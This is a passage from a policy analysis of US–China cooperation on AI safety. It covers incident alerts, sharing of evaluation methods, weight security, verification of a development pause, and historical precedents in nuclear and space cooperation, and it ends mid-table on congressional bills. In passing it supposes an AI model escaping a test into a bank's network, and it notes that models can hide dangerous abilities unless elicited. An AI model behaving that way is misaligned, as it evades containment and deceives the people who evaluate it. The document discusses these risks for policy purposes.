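A government concerned with relative gains, meaning how much it benefits compared with its rival, might accept less safety for itself rather than share safety information that would help China more.

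The decision depends on how much sharing changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms Americans. If "25 percent safer" means that the disaster becomes a quarter less likely, the technique lowers the chance to 3 percent. Suppose also that the 2 percent gain in capability makes the United States half a percentage point more likely to lose its lead. Sharing is then worthwhile unless losing the lead would be more than twice as bad as the disaster.

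If the chance of disaster started at only 0.4 percent, the same technique would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point. Sharing would then make sense only if the disaster were more than five times as bad as losing the lead. So two officials who agree about the technique can still disagree about sharing it, because one thinks Chinese models are more dangerous or fears losing the lead more.

The relative gain also depends on who already has the technique. If it is new to both countries, both get the extra 2 percent and the gap stays about the same. If American companies already use it, only China gains. If Chinese researchers would have found it within a few months anyway, the United States gives up only that much lead time.

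Nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely. "25 percent safer" could mean fewer harmful answers, fewer successful attacks or a lower chance of disaster, and one can improve without the others. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and says that the two sides could discuss only general approaches if technical exchanges looked too risky. This would protect the American lead but give China less help in making its models safe.

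### Incident alerts

An alert discloses a failure, and it may also reveal something about what the system can do. If an American company reported that its model had broken out of a test and entered a bank's network, Chinese officials would learn that the model was good at hacking and that the company's containment was weak, but not how to build the model.

A country gains most from reporting an incident that affects the other country. If an American system malfunctions inside a Chinese network, Washington will want Beijing to know quickly that the malfunction is not an attack, even if China never reports anything in return. Reporting an accident that stays inside an American laboratory gives China information, but benefits the United States only if China reports its own accidents too.

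China's ability to hide its failures therefore justifies caution about reporting domestic accidents, but it does little to justify silence about incidents that cross the border. The alert channel agreed in September 2026 could end up covering both. According to VietNamNet, the worries behind the channel include cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Ion reports that Bessent also wanted, more broadly, to move the two countries from opacity toward more transparency.

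A precise definition of which incidents to report would limit what each side gives away. Bucknall and colleagues say that a shared standard would need to specify which types of incident count, how serious they must be, and who receives what information. The standard still couldn't stop a government from passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the receiver would need its own evidence before believing a message.

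### Tests for dangerous abilities

Testing is the hardest of these cases because a test has several parts, and some are much more sensitive than others. A government can say that it tests models for the ability to design pathogens without revealing how it runs the tests. It can also share the score at which it would consider a model too dangerous to release. The test questions are more sensitive, since a developer who wanted a dangerous model could use them to measure progress. Questions about cyberattacks may also reveal what the government knows about weaknesses in its own infrastructure.

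The most sensitive part is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Testers need such techniques because a model may have a dangerous ability that it doesn't show when asked in an ordinary way. But anyone who learns a new technique can also use it to improve the performance of their own models.

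The knowledge that would do most to make a safety test work is also the knowledge most likely to help China compete. Leaving out the sensitive parts doesn't fully solve this problem, because without good methods for eliciting a model's abilities, a Chinese laboratory could test a model honestly, miss a dangerous ability and release the model.

The United States has a direct interest in Chinese laboratories testing their models well. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and the Associated Press reports that American companies increasingly use them. If a Chinese laboratory fails to notice a dangerous ability in its model, that ability could therefore reach American users, or criminals, within days. Sheehan adds that the United States may not always lead in this field, and that future advances could come from China.

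Some work on testing is useful without being very sensitive. A model can get a misleadingly high score if the test questions were in its training data, and both countries would benefit from better ways to detect this. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models. For more sensitive tests, early prototypes suggest a laboratory could run an evaluation in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. China might then use an American test without seeing the questions, although it would have to trust that the software only ran the test.

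### Methods of securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can often remove its safeguards. Sharing ways to protect weights would do little to improve a rival's models, so the objection about dual-use knowledge is weaker here than for tests.

The main danger is exposing American defences. A Chinese engineer who knows how an American company protects its model weights has a better idea of where to attack. Bucknall and colleagues would therefore restrict cooperation to general standards and keep each company's arrangements confidential. They suggest research on cryptographic protection, common specifications for secure hardware, and ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. Countries already develop cryptographic standards together while keeping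 their own implementations secret.

Better security in China would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful Chinese model, but presumably also harder for American intelligence agencies to find out what Chinese laboratories are doing. A government worried about hidden progress might consider that a serious loss.

Cooperation on securing model weights also has little benefit while Chinese companies publish theirs online, where anyone can download them. It would become much more valuable if China decided that its strongest models were too dangerous to publish.

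### Verification tools

A verification tool lets one side check the other's claims about, for example, how many chips a data centre contains. Developing such a tool is much less risky than using it. Researchers can work on the method with ordinary hardware, but inspectors who enter a working data centre may see what equipment it uses and how its owners protect it.

Joint development still has dangers. A partner could build in a weakness that lets it cheat later, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published research on verification could guide evaders. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would help expose a hidden weakness but also let evaders study the method.

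A country that shares a verification tool gains a way to check its rival's promises, which it cannot easily get otherwise. If either the United States or China built the tool alone, the other would have good reason to suspect that it was for spying. Inspections can be designed to reveal only what they need to. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory, limited the resolution of their sensors.

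*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes an earlier step: the two countries would tell each other where their major data centres are and share updates on what their models can do. This could help prepare for inspections and give each side some warning that the other was approaching a dangerous system. It would also give spies or saboteurs a list of targets, though satellites can probably find most very large data centres already.

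### Can the United States cooperate without trust?

Sacks's objection about verification is strongest against a pause or a limit on AI development. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, the United States could lose its lead. The objection matters much less for an exchange of testing methods, because Chinese developers would want to use a good test to keep their own models from causing a disaster. Sheehan makes a similar point in arguing for exchanges that do not depend on trust. He adds that American officials could learn from technical talks whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a danger, even if they could not rely on Chinese assurances.

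Even a limit may not need perfect verification. Gan models a pause in which each country can cheat and inspectors may or may not catch it in time. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it is caught and the race resumes. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

$$1.0p + 3.2(1-p) \leq 2.5$$

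Inspections remove the incentive to cheat if the probability of detecting an attempt, *p*, is at least 32 percent. Inspectors could miss two out of three attempts and still meet this threshold, which is low because a country that is caught loses so much.

But this is a low standard for a government to accept. If China cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. The payoffs are also invented, and a country that valued victory more would be harder to deter.

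Verification also gets harder as a pause continues, because both countries keep installing chips and a secret project started later would advance faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the beginning needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six. Inspectors must therefore find violations more quickly, and after about 19 months the burden of the necessary monitoring exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating at the beginning, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

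Gan's calculation also leaves out the risk that inspections would expose secrets. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. For AI, this risk may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of inspectors.

Sacks is right that the United States cannot currently verify a Chinese pause. His claim that verification would be impossible is much harder to support, because the tools are still at an early stage. It is also an odd reason to reject joint research on verification, the kind of cooperation most likely to make it possible.

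### When safer technology leads to more risk

Sharing safety information is meant to make Chinese models safer, but it may not if developers respond to better safety methods by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes might drive faster, for example, and AI developers have a stronger reason to take more risks because they are competing.

Suppose a developer can release a cautious model or a bold one. The cautious model has a 40 percent chance of winning the market and a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The bold model has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If winning is worth 1 to the developer and a disaster −3, the cautious model is worth 0.34 and the bold model 0.30, so the developer releases the cautious one.

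Now a rival shares a technique that halves the chance of disaster for both models. The cautious model is worth 0.37 and the bold one 0.45, so the developer switches to the bold one, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. A technique that cut the risk by 90 percent would still make the developer switch, but the chance of disaster would fall to 1 percent.

This example may overstate the problem because it gives the developer only two options. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with the political scientist Robert Trager, shows how developers who can adjust their risk gradually may take enough extra risk to cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The group considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that such risk compensation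 could weaken or reverse the benefit when competitors were not already using the riskiest technology.

The effect is smallest when developers are already taking as much risk as they can. In the example above, a developer that had released the bold model from the start would have no riskier option, so halving the danger would lower it from 10 to 5 percent. This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. If Chinese companies are racing with little regard for safety, American safety techniques should do more good there than among cautious developers, provided the companies adopt them.

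Sharing information about capabilities raises a different problem, because it can change how hard countries race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries that may or may not know how advanced their rivals are. They compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn that they are close. Overall, open information made the race safer than secrecy, except when a small lead was enough to make victory very likely. Many people who worry about losing the AI race believe that a small lead could be decisive, so regular updates on what each country's models can do might increase the danger, even if both sides told the truth.

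### Is falling behind the greater danger?

The third premise is about how falling behind China compares with the risks that sharing reduces. But few exchanges would move the United States from first place to second. An official deciding whether to send an alert must weigh a small loss of advantage against a small reduction in risk. Even someone who considers Chinese dominance the worst possible outcome could support sending it, because the alert would barely change the chance of that outcome.

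The premise applies better to restraint. Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that if American companies paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead". Gan's scenario partly supports him. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. If the leader alone adopts a strict ceiling on monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late in the race and a less careful follower catches up. But if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. In this model, the design of the restraint matters more than whether the other country joins, at least for the first year.

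Keeping China behind could also be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, however, a country that is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile country that is only slightly behind will cut corners for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. If Sacks is right that the gap is six to nine months, the United States and China may be closer to this second situation.

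Protecting the American lead reduces safety, which the sceptics do not take into account. This does not mean the United States should help China catch up. An American government could accept a higher chance of a shared disaster to avoid Chinese dominance, and no model can determine how to weigh one against the other.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to build artificial superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his conclusion but warns that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely accepted. The United States would lose less by sharing safety methods if China wanted useful, widely adopted products than if it sought a decisive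 lead. American officials cannot be sure which China wants, and talks are one of the few ways to find out.

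## What happened when the United States shared safety knowledge with rivals before?

In 1962 the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock for nuclear weapons, with little public reaction. In the 1990s American scientists showed Chinese weapons scientists how to guard nuclear material, and the programme ended in a spying scandal. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from most direct work with China. Domestic politics explains much of the difference between these cases, but so does the kind of knowledge shared.

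### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from setting it off without the right code. It is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's own allies (Bellovin, 2004). Allies were the original worry. By the early 1960s the United States had sent many nuclear weapons to NATO bases in Europe, and officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents at the National Security Archive. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all of these weapons, including those assigned to American forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

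An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been at least as dangerous to Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. American officials hoped Moscow would adopt something similar. They disclosed that the locks existed and why the United States used them, but kept the designs and codes secret because an enemy who knew how a lock worked might find a way past it.

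The speech gave away very little. Soviet engineers could design their own locks once they had the idea, and a lock does not make a weapon more powerful. The locks are close to Sheehan's example of a technique that adds a lot of safety and almost no capability. It is hard to tell how much the speech changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of their weapons.

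But even a lock can encourage people to take more risk. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, so the locks helped the deployments resume.

But the United States refused when China asked for help. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked about PALs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. The legal argument was debatable, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and China had had one since 1964. By 1994 Hecker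 and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China instead.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges, so his account is well informed but not neutral. When he first traveled to China, in March 1994, American laboratories were already helping Russia protect its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and he wanted to find out whether China needed similar help. He visited the country's main civilian nuclear institute and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

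He and his colleagues made the case to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, in a paper that spring. They had concluded that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. For example, the weapons did not seem to have "one-point safety", a design in which an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point will not set off a significant nuclear explosion. Curtis backed the idea, and the State Department approved a programme in July 1994.

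Clinton's officials supported the exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists because they fitted the administration's plans for a nuclear test ban and for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But according to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Officials from six government bodies supervised the exchanges, and the State Department limited them at first to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Hecker had also wanted to work on basic science and weapon safety. He complains that, because of the supervision, the Americans lost the close ties they had built with the Chinese scientists.

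Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, described the work while it was still going on. She managed the China projects at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories. The United States sent no money to China, and each side was expected to contribute. Their projects covered:

- guarding nuclear material and keeping accurate records of it
- checking compliance with the test ban
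- controlling exports of nuclear technology
- modelling how material spreads through the atmosphere

The main project was a joint demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998, in a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The demonstration was meant to show Chinese officials how the parts could work as one system.

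Chinese institutes also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground vibrations from mining, which would help monitors tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been.

The Americans also learned from the exchanges. Their scientists gave a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, and 18 people from China's weapons academy travelled 28 hours to attend. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

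### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, giving it design information "on a par with our own", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

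On March 6, 1999, before the report became public, the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors persuaded a judge to hold Lee in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker nevertheless considers Lee's security violations egregious. In 2000 the New York Times admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

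Hecker says Republicans in Congress wanted to blame the losses on Clinton's policy of engaging with China. That is only part of the explanation, because all of the committee's Democrats also voted for the report. One of them, John Spratt, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that some of its statements would not stand scrutiny, partly because of haste. For example, the report said the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. The Democrats may have been sincerely alarmed about spying, or may have thought voting no would make them look indifferent to it.

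There was good reason for alarm. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably developed some of its weapons faster as a result. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The original inquiry into satellites also had some basis. Hecker notes that the two companies involved later paid over export violations, Loral $14 million and Hughes $32 million.

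But there is little evidence that the nuclear leaks came from the exchanges. The workshops began in 1996, a year after the informant appeared, so they cannot have been the source of the W-88 leak. The committee dated another alleged theft to the late 1970s. It also alleged a mid-1990s theft from a weapons laboratory but said it could not describe it in public, so the programme cannot be ruled out completely. Chinese scientists had also been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s.

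Laboratory scientists disputed the suggestion that the contacts were unsupervised. A Livermore laboratory report, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), described "elaborate controls" in place from the beginning. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues reviewed the committee's work in *The Cox Committee Report* (1999) and found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. The committee had no nuclear weapons experts, according to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying They Beg to Differ*. These critics had interests of their own, since one of them worked at Livermore and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had long promoted scientific ties with China. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky also complained that the committee had listed the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits, an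 objection that doesn't depend on who was right about the spying.

The Jeremiah panel had also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it thought could help with nuclear safety. Hecker says that the government, and Congress in particular, ignored this advice. American agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists. The Chinese government called the theft charge "a groundless, vicious slander" in its rebuttal, *Sensational Lies* (1999), and cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

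### Why the exchanges never restarted

By 2004 people on both sides wanted to resume cooperation. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that he supported doing so. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from the US government saying that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial".

Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, tried to get a written statement that the exchanges were legal and beneficial. He told Hecker that he could get other officials to agree to "legal", but not to "beneficial", because of what the Cox Report had implied. After several attempts, Brooks said the Chinese would just have to get over it. The Obama administration would not put the two conditions in writing either, although Obama had said during his campaign that he wanted the exchanges to resume.

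George W. Bush did less than one would expect from the Nixon-to-China argument. He was a Republican with a tough reputation, relations with Beijing were good, and the exchanges had started under a Democrat. But the letter would have contradicted a report that Republicans still respected, written by a committee whose chairman Bush had since appointed to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. A hawkish reputation may help a president start something new without making it easier to say that an opponent's policy had been right.

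Qian had domestic reasons for insisting on the letter. Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had hurt both men personally. Chinese news media had repeated its claims, many people believed them, and the pioneers of the country's nuclear programme faced snickering. The government even held a gala to give them medals. For Qian, resuming the exchanges without the letter might have looked like accepting the accusation.

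Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. A nuclear security training centre opened near Beijing in 2016 under an agreement with the Obama administration. Hecker believes this work made all of China's nuclear sites safer, but admits he does not know how much of it the military sites adopted.

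The main loss was direct contact with the people who design Chinese nuclear weapons. Talks about weapon safety and how to verify a test ban had only just begun. China's weapons scientists kept working with their Russian counterparts until at least 2020. The physicist Hui Zhang called for the American exchanges to resume with "less sensitive activities", as reported in Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), but they did not resume. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says competition between the two countries has since "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". Unofficial meetings continue.

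It is hard to say how much safer China's weapons would have been if the exchanges had continued. China reported success with a less accident-prone explosive in a 1996 test, without American help. American visitors also learned less than their warm welcome suggested. When Hecker visited the weapons academy in October 1994, he did not know that his hosts were carrying out a nuclear test for a new generation of warheads.

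Hecker's account also supports the sceptics in part, though he still thinks the exchanges were right. In his view, China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them. He attributes much of this to Chinese scientists who came home from American universities and laboratories. Still, people who spend time together pass on this kind of knowledge, and a rule against sharing classified documents would not have stopped them.

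### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is a paragraph that Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, added to a spending bill in April 2011. It bars NASA from using its funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies, unless Congress passes a law specifically allowing it. The amendment also bars NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors at its sites.

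Supporters had security reasons. The Cox committee had warned that technical help with satellite launches could improve Chinese missiles, and China's space programme has close ties to its military. In 2010 Representative John Culberson wrote to Obama that he had "grave concerns about the nature and goals" of the programme.

A condition in a spending bill lasts only as long as the money it governs, so the ban would lapse if Congress stopped repeating it, but Congress has included it every year. Keeping the old text takes no effort, but to remove it, a member would have to propose doing something for China. A president who objected would have to veto the budgets of several departments to remove it. Wolf left Congress in 2015, and the ban was still in place more than a decade later.

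The ban originally also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. The office still took part in meetings with Chinese officials in May 2011, and Congress's auditors concluded that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on them. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use the ban to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. Members of Congress who wanted to obstruct an AI dialogue could use the same kind of spending ban, which would probably lead to the same constitutional dispute.

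Later versions of the ban let NASA go ahead with an activity if it certifies to Congress that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data, and that the work will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. The FBI has a role in this process. NASA used the exception in 2019, when one of its spacecraft observed the landing site of China's Chang'e 4 on the far side of the Moon. In 2021 the two countries' space agencies exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to avoid a collision. The Mars exchange is probably the closest parallel to an AI alert, because each side needed a few facts from the other and learned almost nothing about how the other's spacecraft worked.

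The ban does not cover multilateral work, but officials have sometimes been stricter than the law requires. In 2013 a NASA research centre barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and some American scientists boycotted the meeting. Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment did not apply to the conference because it was multilateral. The agency admitted its mistake and let the Chinese scientists apply. Officials have a reason to be overcautious, since they may have to explain to Congress why they wrongly admitted a Chinese visitor but risk some embarrassment if they wrongly refuse one.

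Critics say the ban pushed China to develop its own space technology faster. China now has its own space station and has brought back rocks from the far side of the Moon, but it was already investing heavily in space before 2011 and might have made this rapid progress anyway. The ban clearly did make ordinary scientific contact slow and uncertain. Even Dean Cheng of the conservative Heritage Foundation suggested in 2014 that the two countries could share more of the data they had already collected.

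The United States kept a broader science and technology agreement with China by narrowing it. The two governments signed it in January 1979, and Hecker remembers visits between their scientists increasing sharply afterwards. The Biden administration let it lapse in August 2024 while the two sides negotiated, then renewed it in December for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also has stronger rules on data sharing and researcher safety. The administration could defend the agreement by pointing to these exclusions, but they also made it useless for AI safety.

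### Why the lock was easier to share

Political risk alone doesn't seem to explain what the United States shared. Washington told Moscow about the locks on its nuclear weapons just after the two countries had come close to nuclear war, but it was still keeping the technology from China in the 1990s, when US-China relations were much better than US-Soviet relations had been. Fear of spreading nuclear weapons doesn't explain the difference either, because both countries already had them.

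In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the complexity of a safety technology also affects how easily governments can share it. A government can share a simple technology by describing the idea, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Scientists from the two countries then have to work together closely, which requires trust.

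The first PALs were fairly simple electromechanical locks, and an engineer who heard the idea could build one. Later versions sat deep inside the warhead and were part of its design. To help China build a modern lock, American scientists might have had to discuss how both countries' warheads worked. Sharing methods for guarding nuclear material falls between these two cases. The principles are public, but scientists from both sides spent more than a year on workshops and visits to set up one room.

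The American programme with Russia in the 1990s also fits Ding's argument. It was much larger than the Chinese one, and Hecker says the scientists worked as peers. But Russia was in economic chaos and Americans feared that its nuclear material would go missing, so the programme had an urgency that the Chinese one lacked. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of other differences.

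Complexity and political risk also reinforce each other. A speech is over before opponents can organise against it, but years of visits between scientists give them time to find something suspicious, and an unrelated spying case can end the work at any point. Politics caused the 1999 collapse, but the exchanges were vulnerable because they depended on continued contact.

### What carries over to AI

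| Case | What the United States shared | Secrecy | Political reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | The idea and the reason for it | Designs and codes stayed secret | Little | The Soviet Union could build its own |
| Laboratory exchanges, China, 1995–99 | Methods of guarding nuclear material and monitoring a test ban | Weapon designs were off limits | A spying scandal | Contact between weapons laboratories ended, and civilian work recovered |
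| NASA and China, since 2011 | Limited data, case by case | NASA certifies that nothing sensitive will pass | Congress renews the ban | A few narrow exchanges |
| Science agreement, 2024 renewal | Basic research | Leaves out critical technologies, including AI | Criticism from Republicans | Survives in a narrower form |

The difference between an idea and a working method also applies to AI. An American official could explain in a speech why companies should test models before their own staff use them, and Chinese companies could act on that without further contact. Eliciting a model's hidden abilities is more like the later locks. It takes practice, and the methods change with each generation of models, so written instructions would soon be out of date.

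An AI exchange could also be blamed for a leak it did not cause. This risk may be greater than in the 1990s, because the US government is already accusing China of extracting capabilities from American models. Any progress by a Chinese company soon after an exchange of testing methods would look suspicious, and the Americans involved would struggle to prove that the exchange had not contributed.

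Congress could also use a spending ban to restrict AI cooperation. The bill that carries the Wolf Amendment also funds the Commerce Department, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A similar provision in that bill could stop the centre from working with China, but it could not stop American companies, which don't depend on government money, from talking to Chinese ones.

Governments owned the nuclear laboratories and decided who could visit them. American officials have less control over what AI knowledge reaches China because much of it is privately held or already public.

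The American lead is also smaller in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. By the mid-1990s, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so the United States was bound to do most of the teaching. Chinese AI researchers have much more to offer in return, which makes a fair exchange easier to arrange. But a government with a lead of only a few months may be more nervous about giving anything away.

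AI also changes much faster than nuclear security. The nuclear laboratories took four years to get from Hecker's first visit to a demonstration in a single room, which was acceptable because methods of guarding plutonium change slowly. If the two governments spent four years preparing to share a test for AI models, the models it was designed for would be long out of use.

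## Who in the United States would punish a leader for cooperating?

In the nuclear and space cases, most of the political punishment came from Congress, and the public took little notice. On AI, lawmakers in both parties are ready to attack a president for letting China have advanced chips, but many accept or even want safety talks. Most voters seem to accept talks too. But pollsters often word their questions in ways that make talks easy to support, and they measure opinion before any opponent has spent money attacking an agreement.

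### Lawmakers on talks with China

On September 18, 2026, a week before Xi's state visit, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sent a letter warning against concessions to Beijing. On the same day, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for a sustained AI dialogue. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they wanted:

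- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing channel for AI emergencies and for reporting unusual events
- action to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties
- talks between American and Chinese AI researchers

The two letters conflict less than they seem to, because nothing on the Democrats' list would have required conceding chips or models to China. Talks between researchers carry the most risk, because some safety knowledge is dual-use. The Democrats were also careful not to sound friendly, acknowledging "much we disagree on" and saying that the dialogue should be "focused and practical".

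One of the signers, Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan, represents a district that Trump won in 2024. Five days later, she separately urged the two leaders to seek common rules on AI. She did so six weeks before the midterm elections, so she evidently did not think it would hurt her party much with voters in her district.

Seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland went further, also on September 23. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, with technical means of checking compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, and compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union (IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026)). A mutual pause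 would be among the most demanding forms of cooperation, and about a third of Senate Democrats publicly asked Trump to consider one.

At the same time, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to tighten limits on China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. Like McGuire, Democrats can want both tighter controls and safety talks. Demanding the controls also protects them from being called soft on China, though many believe the controls are necessary.

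These letters are weaker evidence of political courage than they look. An opposition party risks little by asking for talks, because the president would get most of the blame if the talks went badly. All the signers were Democrats, and the letters do not show how many of them would defend a Democratic president who made a deal with Xi.

In May, after Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue, Semafor asked three senators about the plan, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it because he thought the two leading countries needed "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "very wary" because he doubted that China was trustworthy and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

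Three senators are too few to show a pattern, and party loyalty could still have influenced them. Lankford was backing a president of his own party and might have been more suspicious of the same plan from a Democrat. But Blumenthal's objection was about security, and a Republican hawk could have made the same one.

Support for talks also coexists with strong support for beating China. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest mattered more for America's future than winning in AI, and members of both parties supported keeping the US lead (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In July, House members from both parties took part in a war game about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks. Afterwards Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, called for a "decisive American lead", according to EIN Presswire.

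Democrats won control of the Senate in the November elections, so the party that wrote the letters in favour of dialogue will run the Senate's committees from January 2027. James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia, called for the dialogue to continue in the new Congress, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents in its water systems any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A president who kept the talks going would probably face fewer hostile hearings in the Senate, although Blumenthal will also be in the majority.

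### What Congress is trying to ban

Most of the relevant bills limit what China can buy or rent, but two of them would restrict research cooperation directly.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Ban American companies from AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and ban trade in AI technology | Introduced in the Senate in January 2025 |
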